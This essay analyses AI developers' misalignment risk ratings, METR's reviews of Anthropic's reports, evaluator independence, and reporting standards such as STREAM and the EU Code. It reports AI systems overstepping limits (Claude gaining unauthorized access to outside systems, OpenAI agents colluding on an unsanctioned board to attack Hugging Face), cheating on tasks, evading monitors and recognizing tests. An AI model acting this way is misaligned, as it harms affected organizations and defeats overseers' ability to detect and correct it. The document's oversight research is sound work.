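Each of the three factors is uncertain tenfold, so their product is uncertain a thousandfold. The risk could be anywhere from one in a million, which few people would worry about, to one in a thousand, which most people would find intolerable for a global catastrophe.

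The product reaches either end of its thousandfold range only if all three factors are wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, some will usually cancel. If we treat each factor's tenfold range as a 90% interval on a logarithmic scale, the product's 90% interval spans a factor of about 54 (10^√3) when the errors are independent and 1,000 when they always move together.

In Anthropic's argument, the three factors would probably tend to move together because of Claim 1. If models can deceive their overseers, misalignment is more likely to have gone unnoticed, a misaligned model could do more harm, and precautions would prevent less of that harm. The uncertainty would then be closer to a thousandfold than to 54-fold.

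Anthropic could reduce the uncertainty by measuring one factor well. The fraction left unmitigated is probably the easiest to measure, because people can stage attacks and count how many get through. Narrowing its range from tenfold to twofold would shrink the worst-case range of the product from 1,000-fold to 200-fold, but most of the uncertainty would remain in the two factors that are harder to measure.

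### From "very low" to "low"

The pilot report of October 2025 rated the misalignment risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 nearly the same rating in February 2026. In April, it rated the risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic thus kept the term "very low" even though it said the risk had risen, and changed it to "low" only in August.

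Without a definition, a reader can't tell how close the April rating was to the boundary. The August report defines misalignment and its types in detail, but Mowshowitz thinks that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions and that the conclusion will therefore be "kind of vibey". The pilot report came closer to an explanation. In its review of that report, METR (2025) says the rating means that the models "do not pose a significant risk of autonomous actions" that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. This clarifies the kind of harm Anthropic had in mind, but it replaces "very low" with "significant", which is just as vague. METR agreed with the assessment but called the risk "low", apparently without intending a different rating.

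SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic attributed the August increase to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during evaluations. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic disclosed three cases on July 30, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, and found the fourth in August among transcripts the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

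The four incidents were observed, but people disagreed about what they were evidence of. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic. One concerns a letter to Congress in which Anthropic attributed the incidents to the misconfiguration and said they were not evidence of misaligned goals. The company later backed away from the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have handled the matter better.

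Both explanations count toward a higher risk rating. If the models' behavior was misaligned, the incidents raise the estimate of how often misalignment occurs or how much harm it does. If the misconfiguration caused the incidents, a precaution failed without anyone noticing, which raises the estimate of how much harm would go unmitigated. Mowshowitz stresses the second problem. Anthropic argues that it would notice if its models behaved very badly, yet it found these incidents only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

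Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", but that it had chosen "low" because its overall uncertainty had grown. These statements can be consistent. In the example for Claim 3, raising the chance that models can hide misalignment from 10% to 20% increases the final probability from about 6% to 11%, even though the four arguments are as strong as before. An assessor who has just been surprised should give more weight to the possibility that the reasoning is mistaken.

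Anthropic's view that the arguments still support "very low" is harder to understand, because the incidents cast doubt on the arguments themselves, including the assumption that Anthropic would notice serious misbehavior. Mowshowitz also objects that the overall risk must be at least "low", since Claim 8 rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low" and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. Anthropic could reply that "very low" applied only to naturally arising misalignment, or that "low" in Claim 8 meant "low or less". Either reply would be reasonable, but Anthropic would have to define its terms first.

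Ratings can also change later. According to Mowshowitz, the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons raised a February risk rating from "very low" to "low". The Next Web reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons were not running on some of Anthropic's traffic until April. Anthropic had based the February rating on what it knew then, which turned out to be incomplete.

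Mowshowitz would call the misalignment risk at least "low" and is inclined to say "medium". He doesn't define "medium" either, so his estimate of the risk could differ from Anthropic's by a factor of a hundred, or they could agree on the risk and only use the words differently.

### METR agrees for a different reason

In its review of the sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed with the risk rating of "very low but not negligible" but considered several of the sub-claims supporting it weak. By the autumn, the gap between the conclusion and the argument for it had widened.

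On October 20, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk from the July models was indeed low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Their review was relatively lightweight and used only the internal version of the risk report.

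Their doubt about detection affects how much weight the rating deserves. Suppose Anthropic's methods would produce a rating of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is medium. A "low" rating would then multiply a reader's odds of low rather than medium risk by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. The report could still contain a lot of useful information, but the rating would change the reader's beliefs very little.

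The reason for a low rating also affects how long it will last. If the risk is low because the models have no harmful goals, a more capable model with the same character might be just as safe. If it is low because the models cannot cause a catastrophe, each new model weakens the argument. In terms of Anthropic's formula, METR relied mostly on the expected harm being small. If a new model could do ten times as much harm, the product of the other two factors would have to fall to a tenth to keep the risk the same, and METR found the evidence for those two factors inadequate.

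Anthropic relies on limited capabilities too, in Claim 1 and in part of its argument for Claim 4, where it argues that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe. The company also notes that capabilities and behavior could change suddenly with scale. Mowshowitz expects such a change, because a model that understands the consequences of getting caught has a reason to behave well until it is likely to succeed. If so, a long record of good behavior would be weak evidence about the next model.

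Mowshowitz was grateful that Anthropic had disclosed so much more than it had to, and the report as a whole made him somewhat more positive. But its arguments for low misalignment risk made him slightly less confident that the risk was low, because he had expected stronger arguments and assumed that these were Anthropic's best.

### Words and numbers

Verbal ratings have advantages over numerical ones. A probability of 0.00003 looks calculated even if all the inputs were guesses, and readers may remember the number and forget the caveats. Barrett and colleagues' difficulties suggest that even specialists who set out to estimate confidence can't do it reliably. People who would choose different numbers can also agree on a word. Anthropic wrote of the risks from automated research that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood", so any single figure would have misrepresented its staff's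 views.

A rating that everyone can accept, such as "low", may hide a disagreement that readers should know about. Research on probability words shows that readers attach very different numbers to the same term. A developer that divides risk into factors also needs a way to combine them. If "low" means 10%, the product of two low factors is 1%, and if it means 1%, the product is 0.01%. In Anthropic's scheme, the same word can describe a factor, the product of two factors and the overall result.

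A rating also needs to specify the period it covers. If "low" means a 0.1% chance of catastrophe in each six-month reporting period, and the risk stays constant, the chance over ten years is about 2%. If "low" means 1% per period, the chance over ten years is about 18%. Someone could consider 2% acceptable and 18% outrageous, yet twenty consecutive reports with a "low" rating are compatible with either.

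Anthropic could keep its verbal ratings and publish numerical boundaries for them, such as "very low" for anything below 1 in 10,000 per reporting period. It could also give a range, such as 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, and state how far its staff disagreed. A range that wide would make the uncertainty obvious and help keep readers from mistaking it for a measurement. Publishing ranges would also have shown whether the August change came from a higher central estimate or from a wider range around the same estimate.

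Readers can't compare overall risk across companies unless the companies use the same scale. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make structured, standardized claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. She worries that people are discussing how to audit safety claims before there is much to audit. Anthropic's eight claims are structured but don't use a standard scale. OpenAI's and Google's capability thresholds concern how much harm a model could enable, not how likely the harm is after safeguards. A model at OpenAI's Critical level for cyber abilities could therefore pose more or less overall risk than one that Anthropic rates "low".

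A developer could also define a rating by what it would do in response. For the pathway in which models plant backdoors for their successors, Anthropic wrote that it believed mitigation should be possible and that it would invest the necessary resources "if required". Mowshowitz asks when that would be required, what it would take, and whether Anthropic will commit to it in advance. If "medium" meant, for example, that the company would stop using a model internally until it had fixed the problem, readers would know the practical difference between "low" and "medium", even if people disagreed about the probabilities.

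## What outside reviewers could check

A careful reader of a risk report can tell whether its claims fit together and whether the evidence it cites would support them. But the reader can't see evidence the developer withheld, ask what a vague sentence means, or test an unreleased model. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most of what the public knows about frontier AI and its dangers comes from the companies that build it. Outside reviewers can check some of this information, on terms they negotiate with the company.

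### Access, questions and new tests

In August 2025, Anthropic sent METR an unredacted draft of the pilot sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to review. It also sent a draft critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold.

METR then asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist", similar to one it had used with OpenAI for GPT-5. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm several assumptions, for example that it had not trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous capability, and that nobody had seen the model sandbag during training. METR published the questions but could not publish the answers.

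Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. This matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may simply stop writing them down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure may not have been negligible, so its first answer was wrong, or at least too confident. It revised parts of the risk report and later published information on the problem in another model's system card. No outside reader could have found this error in the draft, and Anthropic had apparently missed it too.

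METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It had completed only one interview when it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is weak reassurance, because if one in five of the relevant employees would have noticed a given error, one interview would expose it 20% of the time, and ten would expose it 89% of the time. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

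The second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, covered Claude Opus 4.6 and drew on more than two dozen questions. Anthropic had reported that the model was significantly better than earlier ones at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It told METR privately that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about this ability but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

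METR could also compare Anthropic's claims with its own tests. While measuring time horizons, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The two counts came from different infrastructure and detection procedures, so the ratio is unreliable. But the 19 cases alone are enough to question how fully Anthropic's training had established an honest character.

### How METR grades a claim

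METR breaks a risk report into its major claims and gives each one three grades. *Adequacy of information* covers whether the developer explained its evidence clearly or left ambiguities it could easily have resolved by sharing more. *Analytical rigor* covers whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether the developer is realistic about the strength of its evidence. *Agreement* is METR's own view of the claim, based on the report and any other evidence METR has.

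METR's best grade for information and rigor is "sufficient" and its worst is "critical". METR called the middle grade "non-critical" in October 2025 and "significant issue(s)" in March 2026, but defined it nearly the same way both times, so the later wording does not by itself mean a harsher verdict.

| Claim by Anthropic | Rigor | Information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk from deploying Opus 4 is very low (2025) | Non-critical | Non-critical | Agree |
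| Opus 4 can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks (2025) | Non-critical | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| Catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions is very low but not negligible (2026) | Significant issue(s) | Sufficient | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the alignment assessment (2026) | Significant issue(s) | Sufficient | Uncertain |
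| Opus 4.6's limits make ambitious harm very difficult under the safeguards (2026) | Significant issue(s) | Sufficient | Agree |

The separate grades let METR tell Anthropic that its conclusion was probably right but that its argument was weaker than it should have been. METR was more confident about Opus 4.6 because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That experience supports Anthropic's conclusion but doesn't strengthen the argument in the risk report.

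The grades also show how one weakness can affect several arguments. METR doubted that the alignment assessment was sensitive enough, partly because Opus 4.6 could probably recognize artificial scenarios. Anthropic had relied on that assessment in its arguments about three of the eight pathways to catastrophe: deliberately poor safety research, poisoned training data for later models, and sabotage of government decisions. METR found significant issues with all three arguments and only "mostly" agreed with their conclusions. It graded the other five arguments sufficient and agreed with their conclusions.

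The scheme has a flaw, because METR defines a "critical" issue as one severe enough to make it significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion. A developer could therefore offer almost no evidence for a true conclusion and still avoid the worst grade if METR believed the conclusion for other reasons. A cleaner scheme would grade the argument as though the reviewer knew nothing else. METR came close to this in its May review of the section on automated research, where it accepted Anthropic's conclusion but wrote that the report did not adequately support it.

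### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic gave METR a draft of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report on February 11, 2026. METR returned its criticisms on February 25, and Anthropic sent a revised draft on March 3. METR published a review of each draft.

In the second review, METR dropped two significant issues, six minor ones, and one that private correspondence had already settled. The first significant issue was that Anthropic had focused on misalignment arising from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, while METR thought it could plausibly arise in earlier stages of training too. The second was that Anthropic had not clearly described the capabilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally in claims that a test could disprove. Most of the minor issues concerned reasoning that Anthropic had left unstated or incomplete.

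METR reached the same overall verdict both times and still thought Anthropic had made too few falsifiable predictions about the long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete. In three weeks of revision, Anthropic had improved its explanation more than its evidence, roughly as one would expect in that time.

METR recommended that readers use the review of the February draft, because it covered the report as Anthropic had originally submitted it. Publishing both reviews was a good decision, since a reader with only the second would underestimate how many problems Anthropic had missed on its own. For the 2025 pilot, METR published only its final review but gave the earlier totals in a footnote. The totals fell from 17 minor and 6 significant issues in an earlier version to 9 and 3 in the final one. Anthropic resolved more issues than the difference between these totals, because some of the remaining ones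 were new.

The two reviews also offer some evidence on whether Anthropic acts on advice that requires new research. In October 2025 METR recommended finding ways to set upper limits on the abilities of models that can do tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours. By February Anthropic was relying mainly on its survey of 16 employees, and METR again asked for more rigorous tests. Both reviews raised the problem of models recognizing when they are being tested, and Anthropic still listed it as a limitation in August. METR had also advised Anthropic to make more predictions about model performance. By the autumn Anthropic had predictions for a future model to show METR, though it may have started making them for its own reasons. These cases suggest that a reviewer can get a paragraph rewritten much faster than it can get a new test, but a handful of recommendations to one company can't establish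 how developers generally respond.

### The October 2026 assessment

METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating had much better access than the reviews of the sabotage reports. Bot Mutiny reports that METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the study for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

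According to Brinsa, this access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received permission to test the unreleased models itself. It could therefore check the conclusions Anthropic drew from benchmark scores, but had to rely on Anthropic for the unreleased models' scores.

Readers of the October assessment can see METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential details from helping other AI developers move faster. It had also redacted five passages from the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, but readers could still follow nearly all of that report's argument. METR judged that publishing those passages would have harmed the company without much improving the public's understanding.

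METR tried to compensate for the redactions with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table and the descriptions elsewhere in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Readers can therefore see which conclusions they have to take on trust, but they can't judge whether the missing evidence is any good. METR also found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

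Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to move faster. METR reported the company's rationale without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. If AI research is already moving dangerously fast, publishing a guide to speeding it up could add to the danger. But the same reason could justify withholding almost any detailed evidence about research speed, and a company that only wanted to protect its commercial lead would make much the same redactions. METR saw the redacted material and could have said whether each passage would help a competitor, as it had done for the sabotage reports. A second group of reviewers could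 examine the same evidence under the same restrictions.

A second opinion would be especially valuable because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its team did not unanimously agree that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. When evidence is this ambiguous, the choice of reviewers can affect the result. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites a similar concern from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, who said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

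### Whether METR is independent

If readers have to trust METR's judgment, METR's relationship with Anthropic matters a great deal. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's, and compared the arrangement to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not.

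Gyges's most serious objection is about personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

The financial objection is more complicated. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it accepts free tokens, and Gyges points out that tokens are the companies' main product. METR also received $10 million from a RAND Corporation program that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving had funded. Coefficient Giving's main funders have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would reach METR, but admits having no proof.

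Gyges also thinks METR is too small and has no real authority. METR has told journalists that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

METR discloses much of this itself. It describes the free tokens as "significant", publishes a conflict-of-interest policy, and promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove. It refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. As worded, this rule doesn't cover investors in those companies, who are the people Gyges worries about.

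METR's October 14 statement on its approach to risk assessment deals with a different danger, that a company could weaken a review without anyone knowing. Under this approach, METR can disclose whether the company redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. Earlier arrangements gave METR less protection in some respects.

| METR's work | The company's control over publication | What happened |
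|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report (October 2025) | Anthropic reviewed the text first | Anthropic made no changes |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report (March 2026) | Anthropic could require redactions or veto publication | METR reworded one minor issue |
| Pilot with four companies (early 2026) | Each company approved which nonpublic evidence METR could disclose | Some supporting details came out without an explicit note |
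| Research acceleration (November 2026) | Anthropic could redact nonpublic information | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

METR said in March that it wanted to move away from general vetoes. That would be an important improvement, because a company with a veto can block only the unfavorable reviews. The published reviews would then be biased as a group, even if each one were honest.

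Gyges is right that METR can't compel Anthropic to hand over a document or delay a model, so the comparison with bank supervisors is poor. METR's staffing also limits how much it can examine. Two and a half people for eleven weeks is about half a year of one person's work, which may be enough to study one question but not to supervise a company.

The evidence on whether METR is biased toward Anthropic is mixed. In October METR wrote that Anthropic's risk report could not confidently rule out misalignment. In November, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, METR wrote that the company had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold. A reviewer that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have published either statement. But METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low or very low in all five of its reviews from October 2025 to November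 2026. This doesn't establish whether METR is biased, because an unbiased reviewer would also have agreed five times if the risk really was low.

Social ties could still have subtler effects, for example on which questions METR thinks are worth asking. The best evidence comes from METR, which acknowledged in its report on the four-company pilot that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies. METR wrote that this affected how it designed the process, including its decision to offer a "silent exit option", which presumably let a company withdraw without METR announcing it.

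Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that other critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Many of its members fear an AI catastrophe, so this criticism could imply that the evaluators exaggerate risk. Gyges, by contrast, worries that METR will be too lenient.

Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review it publicly for conflicts of interest. This would cost little relative to the importance of the decisions that may depend on METR's work. Several evaluators with different backgrounds would also help, provided they examine some of the same evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture as evaluators besides METR, and says Anthropic is in early discussions with others, including Hugging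 Face. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. The arrangement with METR does not clearly meet the last condition, since EconoTimes reports that Anthropic supplies the six embedded METR employees with equipment and office space.

### Reviews of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

METR developed its claim-by-claim grades while reviewing Anthropic's reports. Much of the outside work at the other companies has tested models or investigated particular problems. That work can produce better measurements, but it doesn't show whether the company's whole safety argument is sound.

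METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, and one of its staff, Lucas Sato, later listed what METR had redacted from the report: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He said that none of this affected the conclusions. METR also reviewed the methods OpenAI used to test gpt-oss, its openly downloadable models, and published its recommendations together with OpenAI's follow-up, so readers can see which advice OpenAI took.

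After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR investigated their behavior and reasoning. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), METR's president said that policymakers needed reliable, factual information about what people had actually observed from AI systems. An investigation after an incident can supply that information, but only once somebody has noticed a failure. METR has also tried to get past the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their internal agents. Such tests can reveal weaknesses before an incident.

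Two outside groups tested Meta's Muse Spark. Irregular tested it on hacking, and Apollo Research tested whether it recognizes when it is being tested. The broadest outside assessment of Google DeepMind so far is probably METR's pilot, which also included Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies let METR test internal models, read their chains of thought and review nonpublic evidence about the control of AI agents. METR examined what harm agents could do inside an AI company, why they might try, and whether they would have the opportunity. It wrote a private report for each company and a public one covering all four.

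This pilot used the same questions for four competitors, so it allows better comparisons between companies than Anthropic's risk reports do. But the companies decided which of their nonpublic evidence METR could disclose, though they had no other editorial control over the public report, and they may have approved different kinds of evidence. A company that shared more could look worse than one that shared less. The silent exit option creates a similar problem, because a company with bad results would have had the strongest reason to use it.

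## Reporting standards and laws for AI developers

In METR's pilot with four companies, each company decided which of its private evidence METR could disclose. A reporting standard or a law can instead set the list of disclosures before anyone knows the results. Researchers have proposed several standards since 2025, and the European Union and California have made rules. Nearly all of these standards and rules cover which tests a developer ran and what it found. They differ more in whether a developer must distinguish its measurements from its inferences.

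### STREAM

The most detailed of these standards is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025), published after consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, although much of it would also suit cyber tests. It has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What the developer has to report |
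|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test relates to, the scores that would indicate or rule out the capability, and a sample question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of questions, who wrote the answer key, and how well graders agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version, the active safeguards, and the methods used to get its best performance |
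| Model performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, error bars, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How people did on the same test, or why there is no such comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, predictions, time for review, and disagreements |

A report gets 1 point for fully satisfying a criterion, 0.5 for meeting only its minimum requirement, and 0 otherwise. For error bars, the minimum is a confidence interval or similar measure, and full credit also requires the number of runs. The information has to be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper.

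McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. An average score could hide the most important omissions. For example, 23 of the criteria apply when people grade a test that human experts have also taken. Of these, 18 cover the test and five cover interpretation. A developer that satisfied only the 18 would score 78% without explaining its conclusion.

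The elicitation criteria require the developer to describe its prompts, tools, scaffolding and any fine-tuning. For full credit, it also has to give the token or time limits, the sampling settings and the data used for fine-tuning. If it tested only an earlier version of the model, it has to estimate how much that version's capability differed from the released version's. It must also say whether it tried to get past the model's safeguards and how much effort it spent, for example in hours of work.

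These details let readers judge how thorough the elicitation was, but they don't provide an estimate of the elicitation gap. One of the interpretation criteria comes closer, because it requires the developer to predict how the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months with better elicitation and tools, and what this would mean for risk. For models with public weights, the developer also has to look 12 to 24 months ahead. In an invented example, McCaslin and colleagues have a company predict that users will get about 1.3 times the performance on most tasks within three to four months. Someone could check that number later, but the minimum requirement is only "some statement" about improvement, so a developer could still earn half a point without giving a number.

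The developer has to explain how much each test contributed to its conclusion about risk, name any other important evidence, and say what results would have changed the conclusion. For full credit, it also has to state whether it registered those criteria in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. The invented company would have moved its model to a higher risk level if at least three of five conditions held. These included the model beating the human expert average on two or more benchmarks and more than half of an expert panel calling for stronger safeguards. A rule like this can combine scores with opinions and still let readers see how each one counts.

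Anthropic's account of Mythos 5 and novel weapons would probably do well on explaining the evidence but poorly on explaining what could have changed the conclusion.

STREAM therefore requires a developer to state its main inference and connect it to measurements. It doesn't require labels on individual claims, so a sentence could still mix a measured score with a guess. A report can comply fully even if its risk assessment is badly flawed, as long as outsiders have enough information to notice the flaws. *Declare and Justify* would go further and require the developer to defend every assumption.

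### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate STREAM, so the scores reflect the companies' reporting habits, not their compliance with STREAM. The reports were among the most detailed of their time, and some other companies had published too little to compare.

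OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best-reported test met 11 of 23, and Google's best met 5 of 19. A report combining the best practice from all three would have at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria and fully met eight. Developers could therefore make many of the needed improvements by copying competitors. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no intervals.

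None of the reports met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues single out three: sample questions, full details of elicitation, and conditions that would have falsified the conclusion. Readers would most need the last two to get from a score to a claim about danger. OpenAI had "indicative thresholds" for internal use, and Anthropic published a threshold for each test, but neither company explained in its report what combination of results would have led to a different conclusion.

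The o3 report also shows how an accurate score can mislead. OpenAI ran the virology test in a form with one correct answer per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder form in which the model has to pick every correct answer. On that form, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the matching 59% scores that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

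When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts to Gemini 2.5 Pro's results, the model was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly level on the others. The virology comparison was unfair to the humans, who had taken the harder form of the test. Anthropic reported on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without giving an example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

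The study is limited because its three authors had all helped to write STREAM and, as they acknowledge, reasonable people could score some items differently. They did send their assessments to the companies for comment. They thought reports were becoming more detailed, and that still seems right. In November 2026, for instance, OpenAI separated the tests that were relevant to its danger levels from those it included for information, a distinction STREAM calls for.

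### Evaluation Cards and Audit Cards

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) combines a long reporting checklist with a public database of test results. The checklist is based on a review of 52 papers and covers all kinds of AI evaluation. Under the checklist, developers should say which decisions a result will inform and which outcomes would trigger which actions. They should register their hypotheses, thresholds and decision rules before running the test, and afterwards record any departures from the plan. They should also explain how test performance relates to real-world consequences, and where that link is uncertain. A developer that followed all of this would separate measurement from inference quite clearly.

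Developers have rarely kept up with new forms, so software fills in the database's cards from public material. That makes adoption much easier, but software can't extract reasoning that nobody published. Advance commitments would do the most of anything in the checklist to separate results from conclusions, but they have the least support in practice. Reuel and colleagues left most of them to separate registration systems, and the cards' field for linking to a registration was empty for all 635 benchmarks in the database.

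The database, which covers 5,816 models and about 102,000 results, shows how poorly developers and others document even ordinary scores. In 96.5% of cases, at least one of the basic settings needed to rerun the test was missing, most often the token limit. Both the developer and an outside party reported results for 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark. For these, the developers supplied none of the basic settings, and the outside parties supplied 16.6% of them on average.

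Only 1.8% of all pairings had results from more than one party. Where several organizations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. This threshold doesn't account for chance, which can easily produce such a gap on a small test. Because the database draws on leaderboards and shared test logs, it may also miss settings that a developer reported only in a system card. Still, if about half of the repeated measurements disagree, a score that only one party has reported deserves some caution.

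Readers who open a card see the omissions in plain language, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The cards give no grades or pass marks. Putting a warning beside the score is a good idea, since many readers will never open an appendix, but the warning covers only the measurement, not the developer's conclusions from it.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recommends that evaluators report who carried out the evaluation, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Evaluators should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The assumptions include how the test relates to real-world outcomes, so an honestly completed card would show the main inference, which is from test results to those outcomes. Most of the other items help readers decide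 how far to trust the measurement.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on each item, from 0 for no information to 2 for a comprehensive account. The reports averaged 1.30 on limitations and 1.25 on the scope of the evaluation, but only 0.35 on access and resources. Thirteen reports contained nothing on access, 17 contained nothing on how the evaluators were chosen or paid, and eight did not address assumptions.

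Reports by outside evaluators did not reliably score higher than the companies' own. METR's 2024 reports on o1 and Claude each averaged 0.78, the same as Anthropic's card for Claude 3. Four Google DeepMind documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, so practice varied even within one company. These scores measure only disclosure, so an evaluator who stated that nobody had reviewed the work, and explained why, would get full marks for review. METR's grades for risk reports also cover the quality of the reasoning.

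### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, developers of the most advanced models send a model report to the European Commission's AI Office.

The Code has separate reporting requirements for a developer's reasons for going ahead and for its evaluations. This is close to the distinction between inference and measurement, although the evaluation requirements also cover estimates of risk. In giving its reasons, a developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including its safety margins. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. The scope in Anthropic's pilot sabotage report served a similar purpose.

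The developer must report all relevant evaluation results, explain how it ran and scored the tests and elicited the model's abilities, and compare the scores with human baselines where these apply. It must also supply at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random selection prevents the developer from choosing flattering examples, but five samples can miss frequent grading errors. If graders had misjudged 10% of the answers, five samples would include at least one of the errors only 41% of the time.

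The Code is unusually specific about what a safety margin must allow for: a model becoming more capable after the assessment, mistakes in the assessment, and safeguards that fail. Weak elicitation is one of its examples of a mistake in the assessment, and developers should also consider how accurate similar assessments have been. But the Code sets no size for the margin, which only has to be appropriate, so a developer could defend leaving five points or 25. Developers can also express their estimate of the risk in words, so a rating of "low" with no numerical meaning is acceptable.

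In its safety framework, a developer must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of its models has reached, and explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate. The developer can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and someone could later score either forecast.

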